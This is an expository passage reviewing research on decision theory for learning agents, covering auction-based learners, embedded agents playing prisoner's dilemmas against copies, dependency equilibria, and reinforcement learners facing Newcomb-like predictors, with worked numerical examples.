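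They also prove that such learners exist, using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The learner follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's cumulative allowance grows without limit, so none is permanently excluded.

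One of their allowance schemes gives hypothesis i an amount 1/(n × i²) in round n. The following example (own calculation) assumes that every hypothesis starts with nothing. Hypothesis 1 is "take the $5 and get 0.5", and it wins the opening tie. Hypothesis 2 is "take the $10 and get 1". By the fifth round, hypothesis 2 has saved 0.52, so it outbids hypothesis 1's 0.5 and earns a reward of 1. After that it can afford to bid 1 every time. A third hypothesis, "take the $5 and get 1", loses 0.5 whenever it wins at full price. Its allowance would pay for at most two tests in the first million rounds, whereas exploring at a fixed rate of 1% would mean taking the $5 about 10,000 times.

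The promises matter because a learner that only compared average rewards could rank its rules wrongly, depending on which lists it tested them on. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a learner that picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. Suppose it tries "pick the largest" on the list 0.2, 0.4 and "pick the smallest number above one half" on the list 0.6, 0.9 (these figures are mine, not the paper's). The better rule then earns 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. With promises, the better rule can promise 0.4 on the first list and 0.9 on the second, and earn the promised amount on both.

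Their theory also handles the opposite error, overvaluing an option the agent does not take. In one example, a safe option pays 1/2, and a second option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe one and 0 otherwise. An agent that believed it would take the safe option would value the second at 1, but would get 0 if it switched. The learner settles on the safe option because the second has paid 0 every time the learner took it.

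An agent could instead explore at random to keep its regret low. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the reward of the best option available. Oesterheld and colleagues do not want to require low regret. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability p has regret p²/4. Regret is therefore lowest for an agent that always two-boxes, even though that agent earns 1/4 and one that always one-boxes earns 3/4.

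Oesterheld and colleagues say that their learner comes to one-box in Newcomb's problem. The theorem supports this if one-boxing reliably brings the large reward even when the learner does it only as a test. Applying the theorem to Garrabrant's problem myself, I find that the learner would average at least 0.105 if the predictor foresaw the result of every auction, because taking the 5 would then guarantee that much. If the predictor could not foresee the auctions, taking the 5 would carry no such guarantee. Some predictors cannot foresee them, since a learner with every hypothesis computable within a given time limit cannot, in general, be computed within that limit, as Oesterheld and colleagues prove.

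According to *Embedded Agency*, agents need realistic estimates of untaken actions, but nobody can yet define them. The auction avoids this problem for agents that repeatedly face similar choices, but it doesn't show how to value an action that one can take only once. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes another learner that needs no exploration steps. It chooses optimistically among models of what its actions lead to, but it can keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because some model always predicts that the next press will turn out well. In the auction, bidders who made such predictions would lose money when the predictions failed (own observation).

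The auction learner does not plan ahead, however, because Oesterheld and colleagues define success by the reward in the current round, regardless of how the choice affects later rounds. If a day on the home island gives a reward of 0.5 and the day of the jump gives none, their learner will stay at home, no matter how well it swims (own example).

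## The prisoner's dilemma between similar learning agents

An agent's choice can be evidence of what another agent of the same design is about to do. The standard test case is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself without seeing the copy's move. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but two copies will make the same move, and both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. Meulemans and colleagues also ask what happens when the players do not know that they are copies and have to find out by playing.

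### Universes and coupled beliefs

Each agent has hypotheses about whole universes, and updates the weight w(λ) of each universe λ on its own actions as well as on its percepts. A universe combines a policy π for the agent with an environment ν, which includes all the other agents.

The agent's beliefs are decoupled if the weight of every universe is the product of a policy weight and an environment weight. Its own actions then tell it nothing about the environment, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian planner. If the weights do not split in this way, the beliefs are coupled. For a single universe, the degree of coupling is what they call functional similarity:

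S(λ) = log [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

For example, suppose an agent gives weight 0.2 to playing a copy of itself and 0.8 to playing an opponent with an independent policy, and that a particular policy has weight 0.01 for each player. The universe in which both players follow this policy has weight 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.00208. The product of the separate weights is 0.0001, so the ratio is about 21 and S is about 4.4 bits. For a universe in which the players follow different policies, the ratio is 0.8 and S is about −0.3 bits (own example).

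Agents can be similar because they share an origin, as with AI systems built on one base model or organisms with common genes, or because they arrived at the same solution independently. An agent that knows about the similarity can use its own behaviour to predict others in situations it has never seen. A standard bound on an agent's total prediction error is lower by exactly S when the agent's beliefs are coupled rather than decoupled. Meulemans and colleagues warn that the bound may be loose. For some priors, S is very large in certain universes even though coupled and decoupled beliefs give the same forecasts.

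The agent chooses an embedded best response, which is the policy that SAEDT, the action-evidential theory, ranks best when the agent's model is the weighted average of the universes. Meulemans and colleagues prefer this to a causal rule because it allows forms of cooperation that a causal agent lacks, and because it suits current prediction models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. They set aside SPEDT, the policy-evidential theory, but this makes no difference in a single round, where there is no later action to count as evidence.

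### One round

Let mutual cooperation pay each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and q the probability that it cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 3p. Defecting is worth 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. The evidential agent therefore cooperates if

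3p > 1 + 4q

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If the other agent is equally likely to match either move, cooperating is worth more when the probability of a match exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. A causal agent uses the same probability p that the other agent cooperates for both moves, so it always values defecting more, by 1 + p (own calculation).

The gap between p and q comes from the possibility that the other player is a copy. Let β be the probability of this, and let c be the probability that an independent opponent cooperates. A copy always matches the agent's move, while an independent opponent's move has nothing to do with it, so

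p = β + (1 − β)c and q = (1 − β)c

The difference p − q is then β, and the agent cooperates if β exceeds (1 + c)/(3 + c). This threshold lies between 1/3 and 1/2 (own calculation), so the agent can cooperate even if it thinks its opponent is probably not a copy.

This model can represent an exact copy, unlike the sequential theories of 2015. Only the weighted average of the hypotheses has to allow every action, so one hypothesis can be that both players run the same deterministic program and never differ (own observation).

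### Learning that the other player is a copy

In their main example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each cares only about the reward in the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation or fear retaliation. The payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. With these payoffs, cooperating is better exactly when β is above one half.

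Each agent starts with weight α on the hypothesis that the other is a copy, and the rest on the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same list of deterministic policies. Because the agents have the same prior and break ties the same way, they always make the same move, but they do not know this in advance.

If α is below one half, both players start by defecting. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the list would have defected in every round so far. A record of mutual defection requires one such draw if the players are copies and two if they are independent, so the odds that they are copies are αm to (1 − α)m², or α to (1 − α)m. Each further round of mutual defection that rules out some policies on the list lowers m and raises these odds.

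Suppose α is 0.2, policies that defect forever against a defector have a tenth of the initial policy weight, and half of the remaining weight drops out each round (own example).

| Mutual defections so far | m | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate forever. With the payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, they would switch one round earlier.

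Learning does not always lead to cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues show that the agents eventually cooperate only if α exceeds m∞/(1 + m∞), where m∞ is the weight on policies that never stop defecting against a defector. In the example this threshold is about 0.09. If α were 0.05, the probability the agents assign to facing a copy would never rise above 0.34, so they would defect forever, even though they are identical and have matched each other in every round. A long run of mutual defection is weak evidence of a copy if many independent opponents would also have defected throughout.

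### Equilibria with correlated beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the policies the others follow. A player that considers a different move assumes that the others would not change theirs. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn dropped that assumption. *Dependency equilibria* (2024) reports that Spohn introduced dependency equilibria in 2003 to explain how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defines a dependency equilibrium as a joint belief about all the players' actions under which each player's actions have the highest conditional expected utility.

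For example, let both players cooperate with probability 2/7, both defect with probability 3/7, and each be the lone defector with probability 1/7. A player who cooperates then faces a cooperator with probability p = 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 3 × 2/3 = 2. A player who defects faces a cooperator with probability q = 1/4 and has an expected payoff of 1 + 4 × 1/4 = 2. Neither action is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium. Every q strictly between 0 and 1/2 gives such an equilibrium, with p = (1 + 4q)/3 (own calculation).

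Dependency equilibria are typically this abundant. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) contrasts them with Nash equilibria, which are finite in number when a game has generic payoffs, and quotes Spohn's warning that computing dependency equilibria "seems to be a messy business". *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) places Nash and dependency equilibria at opposite ends of a spectrum and studies the equilibria in between, using a graph to specify which players' choices can depend on each other.

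Mutual cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium, but the probability of defecting is then zero, so the expected payoff from defecting is undefined. Spohn defines it as a limit. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect otherwise. However small ε is, a player expects 1 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) shows that, under this definition, every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two actions each is a dependency equilibrium. It also notes that if the zero-probability cases are defined slightly more strictly, some Nash equilibria are not dependency equilibria.

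The concept is permissive because the limit can be chosen freely. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* proves that, in its models, any outcome that is better than a Nash equilibrium for some players and worse for none (a Pareto improvement) is a dependency equilibrium. Each player need only believe that, if it departed from the plan, the others would be playing the Nash equilibrium (own explanation).

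Meulemans and colleagues adapt the idea to agents that learn. Policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others' moves correlate with its own.
- Each agent's beliefs give the histories that can occur the same probabilities as the agents' actual policies do.

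They also use limits to define beliefs about actions with probability zero. But their concept is narrower than Spohn's in one respect, because the players actually choose independently given the shared history, so a correlation can exist only in their beliefs. The mixture above with probabilities in sevenths fails the second condition. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are subjective embedded equilibria (own calculation).

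An embedded equilibrium replaces private beliefs about untried actions with a probability distribution that all agents share. The modeller specifies this distribution and the possible universes it covers, for example only those in which the players share genes or run the same program. When an agent considers an action, it predicts the others' moves from their true policies if it sometimes takes that action under its own policy, and from the shared distribution if it never does. The policies form an embedded equilibrium if together they make up one of the possible universes and each is a best response to these predictions.

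Suppose that under the distribution the players' moves match 98% of the time. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, because it yields 3 and defecting seems to be worth only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. Mutual defection is not an equilibrium, because it yields 1 and cooperating seems to be worth 0.98 × 3 = 2.94. If the distribution instead holds the other player's actual policy fixed, the definition gives Nash equilibria, and only mutual defection qualifies (own calculation). The modeller's choice of distribution therefore settles the point on which evidential and causal theorists disagree.

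The older concept of correlated equilibrium does not allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In a correlated equilibrium the players receive private messages from a common source, so their moves can be correlated. But a player that considers ignoring its message still assumes that the others will follow theirs.

### The convergence theorem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that ordinary Bayesian agents in a repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs have a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues prove a corresponding result for embedded agents. Their result requires that the game repeat forever and that each player know its own payoffs and see every move. Each agent must also follow an embedded best response, give every history a positive probability, and have a grain of truth about the universe that the actual agents form together.

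Under these conditions, for any ε above zero there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium for the rest of the game. Each policy is an exact best response to beliefs that are within ε of the truth. If the agents also start with the same weights on the same universes, the pattern of play comes within ε of an approximate embedded equilibrium. The identical agents in the example above meet this condition.

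Kalai and Lehrer could reach a stronger conclusion because, in repeated games, every subjective Nash equilibrium leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium. With embedded agents, however, some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium produces, so agents with different priors may settle on behaviour that no common standard would support.

### What happens to the correlation

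In the example with two identical agents, the correlation grows with experience because each matching move makes it more likely that the other player is a copy. This depends on the hypotheses being deterministic. Suppose instead that the agent considers only two universes. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round, independently of the other. In the other universe, each does so with probability 0.1. The two universes are equally likely at first, and the payoffs are again 3, 1, 5 and 0 (own example).

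Before the first round, p is 0.82 and q is 0.18, so cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72, and both agents cooperate. The first universe now has weight 81/82, and q has risen to 0.82, because even an agent that defects would now think both players have the high rate. Cooperating is now worth 2.70 and defecting 4.28, so both defect. This restores the original weights, so the agents alternate between cooperating and defecting forever and average 2 per round instead of 3.

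These agents lack a grain of truth, since neither hypothesis allows for the alternation. But an agent with a grain of truth also loses the correlation if it keeps taking both actions with at least some fixed probability. Its forecasts converge on the true probabilities, and in the true universe the players move independently given their shared history, so p and q become equal and defecting is better. The correlation can survive only if the agent almost stops taking one of the actions (own observation).

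Random exploration helped the agent that was afraid to leave its island, but it can destroy cooperation between copies. Suppose each of two copies cooperates by habit but defects at random in 1% of rounds, independently of the other. Each will learn that when it defects, the other still cooperates 99% of the time. It will therefore value defecting at 4.96 and cooperating at 2.97, and stop cooperating. The copies could avoid this by using the same random numbers, so that they always explored together (own calculation).

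Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting exploration methods to embedded agents so that these agents can escape bad subjective equilibria and reach embedded ones. But under their definition of an embedded equilibrium, an agent that sometimes defects must use the other player's true policy to predict the effects of defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium only between agents that never defect (own observation).

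### Beliefs about moves the agent never makes

An agent that stops defecting also stops testing its belief about what would happen if it defected, so that belief may stay false. Suppose an embedded agent gives probability 0.6 to playing a copy of itself and thinks that any other opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect in the first round. Its real opponent is a simple program that always cooperates (own example). At first, the agent thinks the opponent will cooperate with probability p = 0.8 if the agent cooperates and q = 0.2 if it defects. It therefore cooperates, because it expects a payoff of 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. The opponent also cooperates, which makes the agent more confident that it is playing a copy.

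The agent keeps cooperating and gets 3 in every round. It always values defecting at less than 2, although defecting would get it 5. Its beliefs nevertheless have a grain of truth, because its hypotheses include two players that always cooperate, and it predicts every round almost perfectly. If its initial probability of a copy had been low enough, it would have defected in the first round and immediately seen that the opponent did not match its move.

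The problem is worse when agents do not know their rewards in advance or see only part of what others do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this wider setting any set of deterministic policies, however bad, can be part of a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent need only believe that any departure from its policy would be disastrous. Ordinary Bayesian agents can believe this too, but an embedded agent may also come to believe it by treating the departure itself as evidence that its universe has low rewards. The agent with the two bills similarly took choosing the $10 as a sign of a fault.

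They also show that an agent with these beliefs may never converge on the best response to them if it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and predicts its own behaviour after that. This happens for some choice of the programming language that defines simplicity and some computable environment, even though the agent has a grain of truth. The result also covers Self-AIXI. It disproves the conjecture of Catt and colleagues that the agent would be sensible off-policy for all reasonable classes of hypotheses, and rigorously proves a failure that Wyeth had indicated informally. Agents that look further and further ahead as time passes do converge, without the assumption that they are sensible off-policy, but the best response to their beliefs may still be a bad policy.

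### Universal agents and simple universes

To have a grain of truth about one another, learning agents need a list of hypotheses that includes the agents reasoning with it. Reflective oracles again provide such a list. A program with access to the oracle can carry out an embedded best response. Combining several such programs with a program for the rest of the environment gives another program that uses the oracle, so the resulting universe is already on the list. Meulemans and colleagues call such agents embedded AIXI, and the convergence results apply to them.

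Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about any program that uses it, whereas the new oracle answers questions about the agent's own weighted average of universes. It does not assign arbitrary outputs to programs that run forever, which keeps it closer to Solomonoff's original method. But all agents must have the same prior, and they can make only a limited number of queries before each action, so they can plan only approximately. Both constructions also require all agents to share one oracle. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this builds in some of the agreement between the agents beforehand, and they would like to remove the requirement.

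The universal prior gives more weight to simpler universes, and a universe with two copies of one agent is simpler than a universe with two different agents. If describing each agent takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two copies takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and a universe with two unrelated agents takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues take this as a reason to start with a large α.

The argument is weaker than it looks (own observation). A universe with a copy has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of a universe with one particular unrelated opponent, but there are also about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible opponents of that length, so the factor cancels when their weights are added up. The result then depends on how many bits it takes in the chosen programming language to specify "run the same program again" compared with "read in a second program". If the first instruction is three bits shorter, a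 copy is eight times as likely as an independent opponent and α is 0.89. If it is three bits longer, α is 0.11.

Simplicity also favours the policy of always defecting, which has a very short program. This raises m∞ and therefore the α that the agents need to cooperate. Complicated behaviour is more useful for recognising a copy, because an independent opponent is unlikely to match it by chance (own observation).

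Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior is coupled whatever the language, and that the functional similarity between a policy and an environment can be arbitrarily large. This is because a policy and an environment built from the same subroutine can be described more briefly together than separately. But these results do not determine which opponents an agent will meet or whether α will be above the threshold for cooperation.

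The paper reports no experiments. Its universal agents are incomputable, and Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations will usually lack a grain of truth. They leave open how much of the theory would still hold in that case.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would defect even against a known copy, because their choice cannot influence what the copy does. They would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

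Meulemans and colleagues answer that the do-operator is right for an agent outside the system it models, because its action is then an intervention. An embedded agent's deliberation is one of the processes in the universe, and nothing outside the universe sets its result. An agent that reasons as if something did has to ignore the evidence its own choice provides, which they say can make its predictions less accurate and its behaviour worse.

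Against a copy of itself, a causal agent ends up with less than an evidential agent can, since two causal agents get 1 each and two evidential agents can get 3 each. The charge that causal agents predict inaccurately is harder to sustain, because two causal agents that have learned to expect defection from each other are right in every round. The theories disagree about cooperation, which neither player chooses, so the record of play contains no evidence about it (own observation).

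Meulemans and colleagues say their agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. The words "as if" allow a causal theorist to reply that an agent's actions don't affect which universe it lives in, so it has no reason to give up a reward merely to receive good news about that universe.

An agent can also learn to cooperate without coupled beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that gives weight α to an environment that copies its move. This agent cooperates because it falsely believes that its move causes the other agent's move. The threshold for α is the same as before. They think a large α is harder to justify for this hypothesis than for the hypothesis that the agents are identical. But "the other move equals mine" is a very short rule, so a simplicity prior may favour it as well (own observation).

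Agents can also cooperate by following functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in its copy. Applying the theory requires an account of what would have happened if a deterministic program had produced a different output, and nobody has a precise one. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent be uncertain which program it is running, so that it can condition on each action in the usual way. But once the agent is almost sure that it will cooperate, its estimate of the payoff from defecting depends entirely on hypotheses it considers very unlikely, as in the five-and-ten problem (own observation).

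## Trial-and-error learners facing a predictor

Most of the agents discussed so far plan with a model of their world. A simpler learner has no model and keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. It usually repeats the action with the highest average and occasionally tries another. It doesn't apply a decision theory, but its habits may come to match what one recommends. In Newcomb's problem, which theory its habits match depends on exactly what the predictor predicts.

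### Predicting the policy and predicting the act

Suppose the learner plays Newcomb's problem many times, with fresh boxes in each round, and takes one box with probability p. One kind of predictor knows p but not the outcome of the learner's random draw, and fills the opaque box with probability p. Another kind predicts the act itself and is right 99% of the time. The table gives the average reward per round (own calculation).

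| | Predictor knows the policy | Predictor foresees the act |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with one box taken | 1,000,000p | 990,000 |
| Rounds with both taken | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | 11,000 |
| All rounds | 999,000p + 1,000 | 979,000p + 11,000 |

The best policy is to one-box every time, whichever predictor the learner faces. But if the predictor knows the policy, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing at every p. A learner that measures the average payoff of each act at its current p, then shifts p towards the better act, drifts to two-boxing and ends up with $1,000 per round. If the predictor foresees the act, one-boxing pays $979,000 more at every p, so the same learner drifts to one-boxing and ends up with an average of $990,000 per round.

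The difference is whether the prediction is still correlated with the act once the policy is given. If the predictor knows only the policy, then anyone who also knows p learns nothing more about the box from seeing the act. An evidential agent that knew its own p would therefore take both boxes, as a causal agent would. As in the one-shot problem, a very small correlation between the act and the prediction is enough to make the evidential agent take only one box.

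The drift to two-boxing can be very slow. At p = 0.5 the content of the box varies so much that the learner would need about two million trials of each act before the $1,000 difference between their average payoffs was twice its standard error (own calculation).

Both predictors treat each round separately. A predictor might instead estimate p from the learner's last 100 acts. One-boxing once then costs the learner $1,000 but raises the chance of a full box by one percentage point in each of the next 100 rounds, for a total expected gain of $1,000,000 (own example). This is an ordinary causal reason to one-box, but a learner that credits each act only with that round's reward will miss it.

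### The policies a learner can settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments in which rewards, and the chances of moving from one state to another, depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. It gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, other drivers don't know which to expect, and careful driving probably prevents enough accidents to justify the extra time. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are always careful, people may cut them off, so journeys take much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. Choosing at random each day doesn't reveal this effect, just as random exploration failed to reveal the effect of the policy in the example of the security guard.

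The learners estimate the value of each action in each state, meaning the expected reward from then on, and turn these estimates into a policy. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate except in a small fraction ε of cases. A softmax learner gives every action some probability but favours those with higher estimates, and it favours them more strongly as a "temperature" parameter falls over time.

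Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. If the policy converges and the learner keeps exploring, its estimates approach the true values of the actions under the limiting policy. If some action were then better than one the policy takes, the learner would shift towards it, so the policy would not have converged. The theorem requires only that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and that it eventually almost always takes an action with the highest estimated value. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the first condition if they explore forever, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy.

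In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability p receives an average of 10p when it one-boxes and 10p + 5 when it two-boxes. The only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, which earns 5 per round. One-boxing every time earns 10, so a learner that keeps exploring cannot converge to the optimal policy. Bell and colleagues note that the usual version, in which the predictor foresees the act with fixed accuracy, is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may know the probabilities of its actions without knowing how a particular random draw will turn out.

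A ratifiable policy can be far worse than the best one. Bell and colleagues describe two actions whose rewards fall steeply as the policy moves away from an even mixture. The first action always pays 1 more than the second. If x is the probability of the first action, the rewards are 1 − 100(x − ½)² and −100(x − ½)². The best policy sets x at 0.505 and earns about 0.5. A learner that keeps exploring can settle only on x = 1, which earns −24 (own calculation, except for the best x).

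There can also be several ratifiable policies. If the learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent that draws its moves independently from the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner facing such an opponent can therefore settle only on defection (own application). In a coordination game that gives each player 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise, the ratifiable policies are to always choose A, to always choose B, and to choose A one third of the time. These policies have payoffs of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively (own calculation). The theorem doesn't determine which one the learner reaches.

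A learner that stops exploring has to meet a weaker condition. The actions it takes must be equally good under its policy, but the actions it never takes can be better. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state meets this condition, including one-boxing. Lack of exploration kept the agent from finding the better bill in the five-and-ten problem, but here it could keep the learner from abandoning the better policy.

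### Learners that never settle

Every environment that responds continuously to the policy has at least one ratifiable policy, but the learner may be unable to reach it. A standard example is Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to Damascus or Aleppo with the same probabilities as the agent. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half of the time, which is also optimal. An ε-greedy learner that gradually explores less must put almost all its probability on one city, but whichever city it favours becomes the worse choice, so it cannot converge.

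A softmax learner can mix its actions, and in practice it often finds the right mixture. Bell and colleagues tested one in a variant where the agent still gets 5 if it meets Death in Aleppo. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Its average payoff is about 6.7 (own calculation). They lowered the temperature as a power of the number of rounds and ran 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds at each cooling speed they tested. They counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more at the end, since a learner that always went there would value it at 5. The learner succeeded reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough, and failed more often when it fell faster.

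Slowly lowering a softmax learner's temperature does not always make it converge. In the Repellor Problem, three actions are arranged in a circle, and each earns more reward the more often the agent takes the next one. The only ratifiable policy is to take all three equally often. But close to that policy, whichever action the agent already takes most earns a bonus, so any small imbalance grows. Bell and colleagues, who named the problem, prove that a softmax learner with a falling temperature almost surely never converges on it, provided that the learner explores forever and updates all its estimates at the same rate.

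Rock-paper-scissors seems to have the same effect when the opponent chooses its moves with the learner's own probabilities and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five runs with a softmax learner, the probability of rock did not settle. In another five runs, an ε-greedy learner that explored 1% of the time switched between rock, paper and scissors, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that neither learner converges here.

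Failing to converge is not necessarily bad for the learner in this game. Its only ratifiable policy is to play each move one third of the time, which earns −3 per round, the least of any available policy. Always playing rock would earn 0, because every round would be a draw (own calculation).

Even if a learner's policy never converges, the share of rounds in which it takes each action may converge. For problems with a single state and learners that explore less and less, Bell and colleagues prove that any two actions with positive long-run shares must be equally good when the learner takes either one in every round. In Newcomb's problem, constant one-boxing earns 10 and constant two-boxing earns 5, so if the shares converge, one action's share must tend to 1.

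That act may be one-boxing, even though one-boxing is not ratifiable (own calculation, as are the figures in the next two paragraphs). Suppose an ε-greedy learner explores in 1% of rounds and estimates the value of each act by averaging all the rewards it has received from it. While the learner mostly one-boxes, one-boxing yields 9.9 on average and the occasional two-boxing yields 14.9. Eventually the average for two-boxing rises above 9.9 and the learner switches. The predictor now usually leaves the box empty, so two-boxing yields only 5.1 on average. The learner's estimate for two-boxing soon drops below 9.9, and it switches back. Its estimate for one-boxing hardly changes, because it seldom one-boxes while the box is usually empty.

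Over many such cycles, the learner does slightly more than half of its two-boxing during the short periods when it prefers two-boxing, and the rest as exploration. It therefore one-boxes in about 98% of rounds and averages 9.9 per round. If exploration fades but never stops, the share of one-boxing tends to 100%. This does not violate the theorem about ratifiable policies, because the policy does not converge. Bell and colleagues' results on action frequencies also allow this outcome, because constant two-boxing yields less than constant one-boxing.

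A learner with a bad start may never enter this cycle. If it mostly two-boxes and has a low average for one-boxing, its occasional attempts at one-boxing yield 0.1 on average, so it has no reason to change. The drift to two-boxing is therefore certain only for a learner that measures the payoffs of both acts afresh at each policy. A learner that relies on old averages can benefit because those averages are out of date.

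### The argument from past success

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers a learner that follows the law of effect. In a Newcomb-like problem, it repeats the choices that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. The learner can record which rewards followed each choice, though nobody can observe what would have happened after a different one. Oesterheld argues that a learner that relies on this record ends up following evidential decision theory, and calls the result trivial to prove.

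This is because the average reward after an act approaches the expected reward conditional on the act, which is the quantity the evidential rule maximises. The learner doesn't track whether the act caused the reward. In the toxoplasmosis problem, suppose infection is redrawn each round and the parasite influences the learner's choices as before. The average reward will be lower after petting than after restraint, so the learner will come to favour restraint as far as the parasite allows (own application).

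The argument works only if the learner tries each option often enough and the link between acts and rewards stays the same in future rounds. The second condition fails if the environment responds to the learner's policy and that policy is changing. The reward must also reflect what really happened. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) examines an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who calculates it as an expected utility. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and which of the two describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation.

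For example, an overseer might see how many boxes the agent takes but not what they contain (own example). A causal overseer would award 1,000 more for two-boxing than for one-boxing. An agent that repeats what has scored well would learn to two-box, even if the predictor foresaw its acts perfectly. An evidential overseer that trusts the predictor would score one-boxing higher, so the agent would learn to one-box.

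Bell and colleagues show that a learner that repeats what has paid can converge only to two-boxing when the predictor knows its policy, which appears to contradict Oesterheld's argument. They explain that the learner in earlier work usually assigned values to whatever it chose, such as a whole policy, whereas their learner chooses a policy but assigns values to actions. The argument from past success therefore applies to both learners, but they keep different records (own observation). A learner that tried one-boxing with probability 0, ½ and 1 for many rounds each would record averages of $1,000, $500,500 and $1,000,000, and would choose to one-box every time. A learner that compared the two acts within a single policy would find two-boxing better at probability ½, and would have only one act to observe at probability 0 or 1.

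Which past rounds count as "similar" matters for the same reason. Suppose the learner one-boxed with probability 0.9 for 1,000 rounds and with probability 0.1 for another 1,000. Within each period, two-boxing paid $1,000 more on average. But if the learner pools the two periods, one-boxing averages $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000, because most of its one-boxing was in the first period, when the box was usually full (own example). By pooling, the learner treats its act as evidence of its policy, which determines how often the box is full. An evidential agent unsure of its own policy would reason the same way.

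### Later work on environments that respond to the policy

Research on "performative" reinforcement learning studies the same kind of environment, usually without mentioning Newcomb's problem. Its examples include recommendation systems that change people's habits and traffic routing that changes where congestion occurs. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, which makes it a close counterpart of a ratifiable policy. When the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the policy, only two-boxing is stable (own application).

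Earlier methods converge to a stable policy only if the environment changes smoothly and not too strongly with the policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops this condition by letting the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture before each episode, with the environment responding to the policy drawn. A mixture is globally stable if no single alternative policy would do better on average in the environments that the drawn policies produce.

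Mandal shows that, without further assumptions, a learner may be unable to reach global stability even with mixtures. It can always reach local stability, a weaker condition that weights each possible improvement by how often the current policies visit the state where it would occur. A locally stable learner can therefore miss improvements in states it rarely reaches, much as the agent that never left its island did. Mandal constructs a chain of states where a mixture is locally stable but far from globally stable.

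Randomizing between one-boxing and two-boxing does not help the learner in Newcomb's problem. A learner that one-boxes in a share p of rounds would gain an average of $1,000p per round by always two-boxing if the boxes' contents stayed the same, so only p = 0 is stable (own calculation). The definition leaves out the effect that an alternative policy would have on the predictor.

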